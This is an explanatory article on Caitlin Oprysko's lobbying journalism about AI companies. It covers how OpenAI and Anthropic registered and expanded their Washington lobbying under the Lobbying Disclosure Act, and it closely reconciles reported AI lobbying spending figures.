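# Caitlin Oprysko's reporting on AI lobbying in Washington

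## Who Caitlin Oprysko is and what the lobbying records contain

Caitlin Oprysko is an American journalist who covers lobbying in Washington. She wrote Politico Influence (PI), a daily newsletter on lobbying, from November 2020 until the spring of 2026, when Bloomberg News hired her for the same beat. During her time at Politico, companies that build artificial intelligence began lobbying in Washington. She covered them much as she covered railways, drug makers and cryptocurrency exchanges, relying heavily on public filings. The law requires lobbyists to disclose less than one might expect, which limits what readers can learn from such reporting.

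### Career

Roush (2026) outlined Caitlin Oprysko's career in *Bloomberg hires Oprysko to cover lobbying*, published on the trade site Talking Biz News. She comes from the Atlanta area and graduated from the University of Georgia. She worked on the social desk at ABC News's Washington bureau, where she monitored social media, chose images and video for broadcasts and did some reporting. In 2016 she joined Politico Pro, Politico's subscription service for policy professionals, as a web producer. She also followed major legislation through Congress there, including the farm bill and several spending bills. Later, as a breaking news reporter, she covered the 2018 midterms and the 2020 election.

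Oprysko took over Influence on 9 or 10 November 2020. On Friday 6 November, her predecessor, Theodoric Meyer (2020), told readers in *Greenberg Traurig drops Turkey* that he was moving to Politico's newsletter on the presidential transition and that Oprysko would take over "next week". Her *What trade groups are saying about Biden* (2020) went out the following Tuesday, the 10th. In the last issue of that year, Oprysko (2020) thanked readers for "the warm welcomes to this beat".

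Her departure is harder to date. Roush reported the Bloomberg hire on 24 March 2026, crediting Lachlan Cartwright of Breaker, but gave neither her last day at Politico nor her first at Bloomberg. Politico's advertisement for a successor, *Influence Reporter*, is dated the next day. A week later, Politico put Annie Yu in charge of the subject (Roush, 2026, *Politico taps Yu as influence and lobbying editor*). The newsletter continued, and the law firm Caplin & Drysdale (2026) reproduced, without a byline, a PI item of 2 April about a lawyer it had just hired. An unsigned item from that spring may not be Oprysko's, so its authorship needs checking.

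### The newsletter

An issue of PI is a run of short items under capitalised headings, followed by lists. Oprysko's issue of 20 March 2024, *Anthropic adds first in-house lobbyist*, is typical. It opens with Anthropic's registration, then covers a Senate bill on lobbyists who work for Chinese companies, a T-Mobile lobbyist's move to Microsoft, the industry response to a new rule on car emissions, and a round-up of groups visiting Congress that week. It then lists job changes, new political committees, 21 new lobbying registrations and one termination, the notice that ends a registration. Lobbying entries give the firm first and the client second, so an organisation that registers its own staff appears twice, as in "Anthropic: Anthropic".

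The label "First in PI" marks a scoop but doesn't indicate how hard the story was to get. Some of these scoops are announcements that an interested party gave to PI before anyone else. Oprysko's *Forbes Tate adds a Republican* (2021) broke the news that a White House aide had joined the lobbying firm Forbes Tate, and included a founding partner's praise for the new hire. *Juul turns to Trump alum to lead DC office* (Oprysko, 2025) also leads with a hire under that label. Meyer's item reporting that Greenberg Traurig had quietly stopped representing Turkey came instead from a person who had seen an internal email, and the firm declined to comment.

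Oprysko wrote and assembled the March 2024 issue, but some of the reporting in it is by others. The issue credits Daniel Lippman and Megan Wilson for their help, and attributes the round-up of visiting groups to Wilson and an item about a controversial donor to Lippman. Its account of Apple's campaign against a trade agency is quoted almost entirely from *The New York Times*. Readers can therefore credit Oprysko only with the items that are not attributed to someone else.

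Like any daily, Influence contains errors. Its entries on Politico's corrections page include misspelt names and one substantive mistake, a statement that the law firm K&L Gates represented a coal association that was not its client. That mistake is more serious because the newsletter covers who works for whom.

Organizations that lobby buy advertising in PI. The Electronic Payments Coalition, which sides with the card industry in a fight over fees, sponsored the issue of 20 March 2024, which carried its message against a credit-card competition bill by Senators Durbin and Marshall. The coalition had also sponsored Oprysko's *Coinbase grows its lobbying footprint* (2024) two months earlier. Other sponsors have included AT&T and, for Oprysko's *How Ukraine's lobbyists 'blew everybody out of the water' before the war* (2022), Freight Rail Works, but none of these sponsors is an AI developer.

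Some of the organisations that PI covers, or might cover, are therefore also its customers. Readers ought to know that, but it does not prove that these customers shape the items. The March 2024 issue mentions the credit-card bill only in the advertisement. In the week of Joe Biden's inauguration, Oprysko (2021) wrote an issue sponsored by AT&T that listed the end of one firm's work for AT&T among its terminations. This is weak evidence, because the lists are close to automatic and no issue can show which stories a reporter chose not to cover. It gives no reason to suspect a particular story, but it does not rule out sponsor influence.

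Oprysko reports on AI policy and does not campaign on it. The nearest thing to an opinion in her March 2024 item on Anthropic is a forecast, that the company's payments to outside lobbyists were "sure to skyrocket". That is a guess about the lobbying market and implies no view on how Congress should regulate AI. Politico described the job in similar terms when it advertised for her replacement: it wanted someone who could dig through "seemingly routine FEC filings and lobbying reports" and find a story there. (The FEC is the Federal Election Commission, which collects reports on campaign money.)

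### What the Lobbying Disclosure Act requires

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 (LDA) requires the lobbying reports in that advertisement. The Secretary of the Senate and the Clerk of the House receive the filings, publish them online and issue joint guidance on how to fill them in.

The law defines a lobbyist as someone who works for pay on behalf of a client or employer, makes more than one lobbying contact, and spends at least 20 per cent of the time worked for that client on lobbying activities over a three-month period. A lobbying contact is a spoken or written communication with a member of Congress, a congressional aide or a senior official of the executive branch about legislation, regulation, federal programmes or certain appointments. Lobbying activities are these contacts and the research and planning that support them.

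Registration also depends on how much money is involved. An outside firm, meaning a lobbying or law firm that works for a client, need not register for that client if it earns $3,500 or less a quarter from lobbying for them. An organisation with in-house lobbyists, meaning lobbyists on its own payroll, need not register if it spends $16,000 or less a quarter on lobbying in total. These thresholds took effect in January 2025 and hold until the next inflation adjustment in 2029. When Anthropic registered its first in-house lobbyist in March 2024, they were $3,000 and $14,000. The sums are trivial for any company with a serious interest in federal policy, and the 20 per cent test keeps far more people off the register.

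Whoever meets the tests must file a registration within 45 days of the first contact or of the date someone is hired to make contacts, whichever comes first. The registration names the client, the lobbyists and the issues. The 45-day window explains why, throughout Oprysko's reporting, news that a company "has hired" a firm can be several weeks old. In mid-November 2020, Oprysko's *Downs signs a slew of schools* reported that the delivery company DoorDash had hired a new lobbying firm "back in October". The Coinbase item of 22 January 2024 was about a lobbyist the exchange had retained at the beginning of December.

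After registering, registrants file quarterly reports, due on the 20th of April, July, October and January, or on the next business day if the 20th falls on a weekend or holiday. A U.S. Senate record (2024) shows that one second-quarter report was posted at 2.27 p.m. on Monday 22 July, the last permitted day because the 20th was a Saturday. Another U.S. Senate record (2022) shows that a third-quarter report was posted on 20 October. Registrants file late in the window, so lobbying reporters get most of a quarter's news in a day or two. Terminations also cluster around the deadlines. The PI of 10 November 2020 listed three registrations and one termination, while the issue of 20 January 2021, when the year-end reports were coming in, listed 40 registrations and more than 150 terminations.

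A quarterly report lists the issues on which the registrant lobbied, often with bill numbers, along with the lobbyists who worked on each and the bodies they contacted. It also gives a single sum for the quarter, which is an outside firm's income from that client or, for an organisation with in-house lobbyists, its own expenses. The 2024 Senate record gives a sum of $13.93 million for a registrant at 1615 H Street in Washington, the address of the US Chamber of Commerce. The law does not require a breakdown by issue, so if a company lists AI next to taxes, immigration and defence contracts, the form does not show how much of the money went on AI.

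The sums are also rounded, since the law calls for a good-faith estimate to the nearest $10,000. This usually does no harm, but it can matter in a ranking. The day after the April 2021 deadline, Oprysko (2021), in *Brownstein edges out Akin Gump in first quarter revenue*, ranked Brownstein Hyatt Farber Schreck first with $12.53 million and Akin Gump second with $12.52 million. Each total adds up rounded fees from well over a hundred clients, and rounding alone could change either one by tens of thousands of dollars, so the totals don't establish which firm earned more.

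An organisation's own expense total must include what it pays to outside firms. Suppose a company spends $500,000 in a quarter on in-house lobbying and $120,000 on two outside firms. The company reports $620,000 in expenses, and the two firms report a combined $120,000 in income. Adding up all three reports gives $740,000, which counts the $120,000 twice. If the company has no in-house lobbyists, it files nothing, and the firms' reports are the only record of its spending.

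Even the expense totals of two companies may not cover the same activities. The LDA lets some organisations use the tax code's definition of lobbying, which, unlike the LDA's own, includes lobbying state governments and appealing to the general public. Both Senate records include the code for that choice, "Method C".

An LDA filing has no field for the position taken, so a company that wants a bill to pass and a company that wants to defeat it can file identical words. The filing lists the House, the Senate or a federal agency, but not the members or officials whom the lobbyists met. The Foreign Agents Registration Act, the stricter law for people who represent foreign governments and some other foreign interests, requires agents to report their individual political contacts. Researchers could therefore count the approaches that Ukraine's lobbyists made in 2021, the subject of Oprysko's July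 2022 issue. Nobody could do the same for an AI company from LDA filings. In her March 2024 issue, Oprysko called the LDA the "more opaque" of the two laws.

A company's lobbying filings may omit people it pays to advise it on Washington if their advice never leads to contact with an official. This is legal and common. Raul Alvillar, a Democratic strategist who joined the firm Resolute Public Affairs in January 2021, told Oprysko that he probably would not register because he would be helping clients draw up strategic plans.

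Registrants also write these reports themselves, and prosecutions for failing to file are rare. In December 2020 Oprysko (2020) reported that federal prosecutors were looking into whether lobbying for a presidential pardon had broken the LDA, only the second known investigation of its kind in the law's 25 years. A filing is good evidence that a lobbying relationship exists, since few people would invent one, but a missing filing is much weaker evidence that there is none.

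### Super PACs and nonprofits

Two other kinds of organisation also spend money on policy, under different rules from lobbyists. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. It reports to the FEC and must name every donor who gives more than $200 in a year, with their address, occupation and employer. When it pays for an advertisement urging people to vote for or against a candidate, it must report the candidate's name, the amount spent, and whether it supported or opposed them. Close to an election, it must report spending of $1,000 or more within 24 hours. The public can therefore learn which side a super PAC is on in a race, whereas LDA filings don't show which side of a bill a client is on. But the reports don't explain why the super PAC chose that side, and its advertisements may not either, because an AI company's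 money may pay for advertisements about the cost of living.

A 501(c)(4), named after a section of the tax code, is a nonprofit that may lobby without limit and do some election work, as long as election work is not its main purpose. Like any other organisation, it must register if its lobbying of Congress exceeds the LDA thresholds. Its annual tax return, Form 990, is public and lists its revenue, spending, leading officers' pay and larger grants to other organisations. The return may not become public until most of a year or more after the spending, and it generally does not name donors. A 501(c)(4) that pays directly for election advertising must report the spending to the FEC and name donors who gave to influence elections, but it does not have to name those who made general donations.

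A 501(c)(4) may also give to a super PAC. The super PAC correctly reports the nonprofit as its donor, but the nonprofit's own donors usually stay undisclosed.

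## Reading a registration: how OpenAI and Anthropic set up in Washington

OpenAI first appeared in the federal lobbying records in the autumn of 2023, about a year after it released ChatGPT. Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff, already had lobbyists listed there. Oprysko led the newsletter with an item of a few paragraphs on each company's first in-house lobbyist. Both items start from a public form, so readers can check which details came from the form and which she found elsewhere.

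### OpenAI registers

In *OpenAI registers to lobby*, Oprysko (2023) reported on 17 November that OpenAI had registered its first federal lobbyists. The law firm DLA Piper registered Tony Samp and Steven Phillips, whose work for OpenAI dated from 2 October. OpenAI itself registered Chan Park, its head of US policy and partnerships, from 3 October. The list of registrations at the end of the issue therefore has two entries for OpenAI, one filed by DLA Piper and one by OpenAI.

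The registration deadlines explain the timing of Oprysko's story. The 45-day window gave DLA Piper until 16 November to register and OpenAI until 17 November, the day the story came out. The law allowed three people to lobby for OpenAI for more than six weeks with no public record of it.

OpenAI's board removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, just before that issue went out, and Oprysko mentioned this in her sentence about Samp and Phillips. His removal could not have prompted the registrations, though readers might have linked the two events because they appeared in the same sentence. The lobbyists had started in early October, and that start date determined their filing deadlines.

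Oprysko wrote that Samp and Phillips "have been lobbying" since 2 October, which is slightly more than a registration can establish. The form's "effective date" can be the day of hiring, so the first conversation with a congressional office may have come later.

The registrations described the issues broadly. DLA Piper listed proposals and oversight affecting the "safe development and deployment" of AI, and Park listed AI research and development. In Oprysko's account of the forms, neither registrant named a bill. Later disclosures were more specific. *Lobbying by OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, a ProPublica page compiled from the disclosures that name Samp and Phillips, lists four bills. One of them, the CREATE AI Act, came from Samp's former boss, Senator Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat. That suggests why OpenAI might have wanted Samp, but it doesn't establish that he and Heinrich discussed the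 bill.

Oprysko mostly added details about the lobbyists' careers. Registrants must list any senior government or congressional posts that a lobbyist held in the previous twenty years. The disclosures list three congressional jobs for Samp, two of them with Heinrich, and none for Phillips. Oprysko added that Samp had been the founding director of the Senate's AI Working Group, which probably mattered more to an AI company than any of those three jobs. She also reported Park's career outside government, which registrants do not have to list. Park had worked for the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy and then, from 2019, for Microsoft, OpenAI's main corporate backer.

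Oprysko's most useful addition was that DLA Piper had helped Altman prepare for a Senate hearing in May 2023, which she credited to her Politico colleague Brendan Bordelon, who had reported it some months earlier. The relationship therefore began at least four months before the date on the form. DLA Piper could do this work without registering because someone who coaches a witness has no contact with officials in doing so.

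Altman's own meetings could also stay out of the records, because under the 20 per cent test they need not have made him a lobbyist. Semafor, a news site, wrote in 2024 that he had made multiple trips to Washington to meet lawmakers and officials since the launch of ChatGPT. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hires Akin Gump to Lobby in DC on 'Hard' Regulation Task*, published that December, cited the disclosures and stated that OpenAI "had yet to lobby in front of Congress" before the fourth quarter of 2023. That summarises the disclosures fairly, but it is probably wrong about what the company had been doing. Oprysko was more careful, calling Samp, Phillips and Park the first *registered* lobbyists and writing that the filings "potentially" signalled a shift.

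She also noticed that OpenAI was still advertising for someone to lead its work with Congress. The posting was relevant to a question that came up a few days later, though a job posting is weak evidence of anything except intent.

### The board crisis and the unnamed lobbyists

OpenAI rehired Altman on the night of 21 November. The next day Oprysko (2023), in *How the OpenAI ouster that wasn't is playing on K Street*, asked what the episode meant for AI regulation. She could not answer that from filings, so she relied on unnamed lobbyists. They told her they felt no additional urgency. They expected lawmakers, who had concentrated on the models until then, to take more interest in how AI companies govern themselves. They also thought regulators might examine OpenAI's ties to Microsoft more closely. They disagreed about whether the episode would weaken or strengthen Altman's standing in Congress.

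The sourcing is thin, with all the direct quotations coming from two people, one described as working in the industry and the other as a tech lobbyist. Oprysko granted the industry source anonymity "to discuss fluid developments". She did not disclose either person's clients, so readers could not tell whether they were hearing from, for example, a lobbyist for a competitor of OpenAI or a lobbyist for Microsoft, who would have had quite different reasons to talk about Altman's "baggage".

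Still, the lobbyists' claim of "no additional urgency" is easier to believe than their prediction of new questions about governance. Lobbyists earn more when clients feel that events are moving fast, so the claim went against their commercial interest. The prediction didn't, because new questions give clients a reason to hire help.

Oprysko's item ran in the issue of 22 November, which lists eight new registrations. She could not have known from that day's records that OpenAI had hired a second outside firm the day before. Akin Gump's *Lobbying Registration* (2023) has an effective date of 21 November, but the firm did not sign the form until 22 December, 31 days after the engagement began and two weeks before the deadline.

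Akin, one of the largest lobbying practices in Washington, assigned four people to OpenAI. Ed Pagano had been the Obama White House's liaison to the Senate, and Reginald Babin had been chief counsel to the Democratic Senate leader, Chuck Schumer. Casey Higgins had worked for the Republican Speaker Paul Ryan. The fourth, Hans Rickhoff, listed no government post. Bloomberg Law reported the hire before the end of the year and noted that Akin had started work during the upheaval.

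That is accurate, but it doesn't follow that the upheaval caused the hire. The board removed Altman on a Friday and the engagement took effect the following Tuesday, so a hire made in response would have been very quick, though not impossible. OpenAI was also already expanding in Washington. It had hired DLA Piper and Park in October and had been advertising for a congressional lead since the autumn. A registration has no field for the client's reasons, and the dates fit either explanation.

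### Whether the predictions held

The prediction about corporate governance came partly true, but state officials applied the pressure that had the clearest effect. The consumer group Public Citizen cited the events of November 2023 when it asked California's attorney general to investigate whether OpenAI's nonprofit parent was still pursuing its stated purpose or was now controlled by the for-profit business. In October 2025 Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, finished reviewing OpenAI's plan to restructure that business as a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose alongside profit. Under the terms set out in Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the nonprofit's board had to include, within a year, at least two directors who did not sit on the corporation's board, one of them the chair of the Safety and Security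 Committee. The attorney general must also receive advance notice of significant governance changes.

These are the kinds of questions the lobbyists had in mind, but they came two years later, and the restructuring was their immediate cause. Congress seems to have pursued such questions less. The four bills that ProPublica lists for DLA Piper's work deal with AI research, deceptive election material, and the risks and accountability of AI systems, and none is mainly about how an AI company's board should work. But one firm's list is a small sample, and members of Congress can ask about governance without writing a bill.

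The lobbyists' predictions about Microsoft were more accurate. In January 2024 the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into partnerships between large technology companies and AI developers, and ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, and Anthropic's investors Amazon and Google to provide information. One of Oprysko's sources had expected scrutiny of roughly this breadth. The lobbyists disagreed with one another about Altman's standing, so there is no shared prediction to check.

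The lobbyists' claim of "no additional urgency" is harder to judge. OpenAI kept hiring, and it engaged a third outside firm, Hogan Lovells, from 11 January 2024, according to a U.S. Senate record. But the lobbyists were describing the mood among people who work on AI policy, and one client's contracts are a poor measure of that.

### Anthropic registers

Anthropic's *Lobbying Registration* (2024) took effect on 19 March 2024. Rachel Appleton, its only listed lobbyist, signed it that afternoon, and Oprysko reported it the next day. On paper the lag was one day, compared with more than six weeks for OpenAI.

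But Oprysko also reported that Appleton had joined Anthropic "in the fall", which is not on the form. Anthropic had therefore employed her for several months before registering her as a lobbyist. The filing was not necessarily late, since Appleton may have spent those first months on policy work that did not meet the LDA's tests. The effective date is only a legal starting point, and a company may have begun building its Washington operation some time earlier.

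The form gives Appleton's government career in more detail than the item does, listing work for Representative Derek Kilmer, the Senate Judiciary Committee, the Justice Department's legislative affairs office and the Drug Enforcement Administration, where Appleton was chief policy officer. Oprysko left out Kilmer but added the company's investors and a comment from a spokesperson, Jennifer Martinez, about telling policymakers "what we're seeing at the frontier" and helping to promote safe and reliable AI. The comment is little more specific about what Anthropic wanted from Congress than the form's entry, "Artificial intelligence policy".

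Anthropic had hired outside lobbyists before Appleton became its first on staff. Oprysko wrote in March 2024 that the company had hired two firms "last January": Aquia Group, where Stoney Burke, formerly a lobbyist for Amazon's cloud business, handled the account, and Tower 19, where Jed Bhuta did. The phrase could mean January 2023 or January 2024, and Legis1, a political data service, counts Anthropic's lobbying from March 2023. The registrations show that both engagements took effect on 23 January 2023, so Oprysko had the right month and meant the previous year. Legis1 may have counted from the day the forms were filed, since the 45-day filing window ran until 9 March.

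Anthropic had outside lobbyists more than eight months before OpenAI did, although OpenAI was the first to have a lobbyist on staff. In the spring of 2023, when ChatGPT dominated discussion of AI in Congress, Anthropic was the only one of the two in the lobbying records.

Tower 19's registration lists its client as "Aquia Group on behalf of Anthropic", which suggests that Tower 19 was Aquia's subcontractor. Oprysko reported that Anthropic paid the two firms $280,000 in 2023. If Aquia paid Tower 19 out of its own fee, a total reached by adding the two firms' income would count some of that money twice.

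### How both operations grew

Anthropic hired most of its outside lobbying firms after Donald Trump returned to the White House. It added Continental Strategy in 2025 and then, according to Legis1, Fierce Government Relations, which put six lobbyists on the account. On 24 June 2026, Oprysko, by then at Bloomberg, reported in *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech* that Anthropic had added three firms at the end of 2025 and three more since the beginning of 2026, among them Ballard Partners, which has ties to Trump. That would bring its total to nine if it kept all its earlier firms.

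Ballard is the only one of these firms that Oprysko named in her article. The Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* identifies Avenue Solutions, which advertises its relationships with Democrats, as another recent addition, and describes Aquia and Continental as firms created by Republican lobbyists. Congress.wiki, a site that compiles disclosures, also lists Navigators Global. Anthropic was evidently buying access to both parties. Oprysko mentioned the Ballard hire alongside the company's dispute with the Trump administration, which had moved to designate Anthropic a national security threat, but she did not report that the dispute led to the hire.

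OpenAI spread its outside work in a similar way, though over fewer firms. After DLA Piper, Akin and Hogan Lovells, it retained Miller Strategies, the firm of Republican fundraiser Jeff Miller. Miller also appears in Oprysko's issue of 17 November 2023, a few lines below OpenAI, as a lobbyist for a conservative business group. By the end of 2025, OpenAI had paid Miller's firm more than it had paid either Akin or DLA Piper, according to the Revolving Door Project, which investigates corporate influence on government. In July 2024, OpenAI also joined BSA, a software trade association whose members include Microsoft and Oracle, according to Semafor. Trade associations lobby in their own names, so BSA's filings don't separate its work for OpenAI from its work for other members.

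The in-house teams grew too. At the end of 2023, Park was OpenAI's only employee registered to lobby. By the third quarter of 2025 the company had four, according to Legis1, including former senior aides to the Republican senator Lindsey Graham and the Democratic representative Grace Meng. Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI Lobbying Hires Show Industry's All-Out Influence Approach* (2026) reported in April that OpenAI had recruited lobbying and policy executives from Meta, TikTok and Google. Bloomberg had announced Oprysko's hiring by then, but the story's byline is unconfirmed, so it should not count as hers.

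Anthropic (2026) listed seven in-house lobbyists in its report for the first quarter of that year, and Appleton was not among them. Appleton may not have left, since a quarterly report names only the people who lobbied in that quarter. The lobbying issues, described in 2024 as "Artificial intelligence policy", had become a long list that included export controls, energy permits, children's online safety, health care and military procurement. But the report puts all seven names under each of its three headings (computing, science and defence), so readers cannot tell who worked on what. The lobbyists contacted the House, the Senate and the White House. In the next quarter they also met officials at the Commerce and Treasury departments, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

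Readers can also use a report like this to correct press coverage. In 2025 Semafor's *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* named Benjamin Merkel as one of the Anthropic policy staff who had worked for Republicans. The Benjamin Merkel in Anthropic's report worked for Senator Patty Murray, a Democrat, for more than a decade and then in Joe Biden's White House for a year. Semafor had his party wrong, unless Anthropic employed two people of that name.

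Other parts of the expansion left little or no trace in the lobbying records. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Maker Enlists Humans to Win Over Fans in D.C. and Beyond* (2024) reported that OpenAI hired Chris Lehane, a Democratic political strategist, in April 2024. In September 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its co-founder Jack Clark planned to visit congressional leaders and committee heads during a week of company events, according to Axios' *Inside Anthropic's D.C. blitz* (2025). The following year, Anthropic announced that it would triple its policy team under a new head, Sarah Heck, and open a permanent Washington office that spring, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up D.C. presence*, which got the plans from the company. *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI was also opening a Washington office, according to a summary by the website AI Directory.

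In September 2026 OpenAI made three hires for state policy. Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (2026) reported that one of them, Senator Schumer's daughter Jessica Schumer, came from Amazon to run policy and partnerships across the Northeast. Washington Examiner's *OpenAI hires Chuck Schumer's daughter as lead government outreach during regulatory talks* (2026) tied the appointment to fights on Capitol Hill, but the job Axios described is regional. Talks with governors and state legislators are not lobbying contacts under the LDA, so if she keeps to that job, she need not be listed on any federal registration.

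## Counting what is spent on AI lobbying

Lobbying registrations show whom a company has hired, but the amounts appear later, in quarterly reports. On 24 June 2026, Oprysko reported the total for AI across K Street, the Washington lobbying business.

### Oprysko's June 2026 article

Outside firms earned more than $53 million in AI-related lobbying revenue in the first quarter of 2026, 36 per cent more than a year earlier, Oprysko wrote. Bloomberg Government, a Bloomberg service for people who follow federal policy, estimated the figure by searching the firms' filings for mentions of AI and adding up what the clients in those filings paid. Its analysts also found more than 100 organisations that had hired lobbyists for the first time.

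Microsoft paid outside firms the most, over $772,000. Coretsu, a little-known startup that offers AI tools to government, came second, paying five firms $610,000. Anthropic came fourth with $490,000, and OpenAI paid $330,000. At the low end, the drone maker Lucid Bots paid $30,000 and Character AI, whose users design AI characters, paid $40,000. Mehlman Consulting earned more from AI than any other lobbying firm, but its $2.5 million was only about 5 per cent of the total.

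The lobbyists Oprysko interviewed gave several reasons for the growth. Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy thought companies had been lobbying on AI "in the abstract" a year earlier, and that the government had since begun to act. Oprysko's examples of government action included bills in Congress, an executive order on cybersecurity, and a ban on Anthropic giving foreign nationals access to its most advanced models. Many newcomers had no particular bill in mind. Some hoped to sell AI tools to federal agencies and wanted introductions to procurement officials, while others were paying for early warning of new rules. Lobbyists also mentioned public worry about privacy, safety and jobs, and opposition to new data centres.

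All these explanations come from people who sell lobbying. Hoefer's remark that "sitting it out is the expensive option" also promotes the firm, and Mehlman Consulting reposted the article on its website. The explanations also come from a small group of people who are quoted repeatedly. Hoefer, Alex Vogel and Joel Richard had already given their views in Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* in March, as had Hoefer and Bruce Mehlman in Axios' *How AI swallowed tech lobbying in 2025*. The procurement motive has the best support, because some of it came from a client. Alex Handy, the founder of Coretsu, complained to Oprysko that Washington's technology was stuck in 1995. That complaint is a sales pitch and has little to do with how Congress should regulate AI.

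### Outside fees and company totals

Oprysko reported that Microsoft paid outside firms about $772,000 for work that touched on AI and spent nearly $2.4 million on all its lobbying in the quarter. Company totals include outside fees, so the smaller sum should be part of the larger one.

Microsoft probably spent somewhere between $772,000 and $2.4 million on AI lobbying. The lower figure leaves out any AI work by the company's own lobbyists. It isn't a firm minimum, though, because outside firms may have spent part of it on other subjects. The higher figure includes work on tax, digital trade and software patents, subjects that Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) lists from Microsoft's filing.

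Anthropic's total for the quarter, $1.56 million, also includes the $490,000 it paid to outside firms, and OpenAI's total of $1.02 million includes $330,000 in such payments. Adding the two figures for each company would give $2.05 million for Anthropic and $1.35 million for OpenAI, overstating each company's spending by almost a third.

Small choices in counting also change the reported figures. Axios rounded Anthropic's total to $1.6 million and calculated a rise of 344 per cent on the first quarter of 2025, when the company spent $360,000. *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026), by Issue One, a group that campaigns on money in politics, gives 333 per cent, which matches the unrounded figure. Issue One also put Microsoft's spending at $2.6 million, more than Oprysko did, and the two may have counted different subsidiaries. That choice probably contributes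 to the gap between Axios' figure of $2.9 million for Google and Issue One's $4.1 million for its parent company, Alphabet.

### Whether the growth figures fit together

The figures behind Oprysko's article, a 36 per cent rise to $53 million, imply that firms' AI-related revenue was about $39 million in the first quarter of 2025. That is hard to reconcile with Bloomberg Government's March article, in which Kate Ackley, John Woolley and Ava Mandoli reported $37.2 million for the fourth quarter of 2025 and called it a record.

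Earlier figures make the mismatch worse. In December, Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts* (2025), by Ackley and Woolley, put AI lobbying in the first three quarters of 2025 at almost $92 million, or about $31 million a quarter. If the first quarter had accounted for $39 million, the next two would have averaged less than $27 million. AI lobbying would then have fallen by about a third in the middle of a year when K Street as a whole was breaking records.

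A change of method could explain this. Ackley and her colleagues described their method in both articles. They searched outside firms' filings for more than 30 keywords and added up the income on every filing that matched. The keywords include "artificial intelligence" and "large language model", but also "robotics", "internet of things", "smart glasses" and "autonomous vehicles". They counted the whole payment even when AI was one subject among many. If a hospital chain paid a firm $100,000 to lobby on Medicare and the filing mentioned AI once, all $100,000 would count.

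The analysts left out the reports that companies file on their own lobbying. Adding those reports for 2026 would probably have raised the total by far more than the gap, since Meta spent $7.1 million on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026 and Amazon spent $4.4 million. Oprysko also described the $53 million as K Street's revenue, which suggests that it covers only outside firms.

A longer list of keywords is more plausible. The list in the December and March articles does not include "data center", although data centres had become one of the main subjects of AI lobbying by 2026. Adding the term would raise the totals for both years and could leave the growth rate about the same. This is a guess, because Oprysko's article does not describe a method. Analysts might instead have revised the 2025 figures as late or corrected filings came in, probably after 7 May, when Bloomberg Government's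 *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026) still gave $130 million for all of 2025.

The figures therefore can't be used to measure growth from one quarter to the next. Comparing $37.2 million with $53 million would imply that AI lobbying grew by more than 40 per cent in three months, and nothing supports that. The annual growth rates are more reliable, provided the analysts counted both years in each comparison the same way. The March article reports a rise of 38 per cent for the last quarter of 2025, close to the 36 per cent Oprysko reports for the following quarter.

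The keywords also affect when the boom appears to start. Ackley and her colleagues found almost $420 million in AI-related revenue since 2019, nearly $300 million of it after the start of 2023. The other $120 million or so came from the previous four years, most of them before ChatGPT existed. Much of that earlier money may have paid for lobbying on driverless cars and connected devices.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have spent since 2023

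Company totals avoid the keyword problem, but they include spending on every subject the company lobbied on. Anthropic's figure for 2023 is instead the income its outside lobbying firms received from it.

| Period | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $260,000 | $280,000 (outside firms) |
| 2024 | $1.76 million | $720,000 |
| 2025 | $2.99 million | a little over $3 million (estimate) |
| First quarter of 2026 | $1.02 million | $1.56 million |
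| Second quarter of 2026 | $1.2 million | $1.97 million |

OpenAI's figures for 2023 and 2024 come from PowerMap (2026), a little-known website that would be weak evidence by itself, but they agree with better sources. TechCrunch's *AI companies upped their federal lobbying spend in 2024 amid regulatory uncertainty* (2025) gives combined totals for OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere, a smaller AI developer, of $610,000 in 2023 and $2.71 million in 2024. Subtracting OpenAI's share and Cohere's ($70,000 in 2023 and $230,000 in 2024) leaves $280,000 and $720,000 for Anthropic. Oprysko reported the same 2023 figure for Anthropic in March 2024.

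PowerMap puts OpenAI's lobbying spending at $2.1 million for the first nine months of 2025. OpenAI's *Lobbying Report* (2026) adds $890,000 for the last three. The total of $2.99 million is consistent with Bloomberg Government's *Lobbying Spending Splurge Rockets Trump-Linked Firm to the Top*, which reports that the company's spending rose nearly 70 per cent to nearly $3 million.

Anthropic's 2025 total has to be estimated from several reports. According to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a *Financial Times* story, the company spent $3.53 million in the first half of 2026, nearly three times as much as a year earlier. That puts the first half of 2025 at about $1.2 or $1.3 million. Legis1 reports $1.01 million for the third quarter, and the Washington Examiner reports $1.1 million for the fourth. The sum is $3.3 to $3.4 million, which is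 probably slightly too high, since the Examiner's third-quarter figure is also higher than Legis1's. Axios reports that Anthropic spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, so the 2025 total should be below $3.53 million.

Running totals for Anthropic are less reliable. Legis1 counted $4.94 million by the third quarter of 2025, but the company's yearly figures add up to only about $3.3 million for that period. Legis1 drew on 36 filings, though Anthropic had owed only seven quarterly reports by then. Most of the others must have come from its outside firms, so Legis1 seems to have counted some fees twice. The Examiner's total of just over $5.1 million since 2023 looks too high for the same reason. Its 2023 figure of $210,000 is lower than Oprysko's, perhaps because it left out Tower 19, whose formal client was Anthropic's other firm, Aquia.

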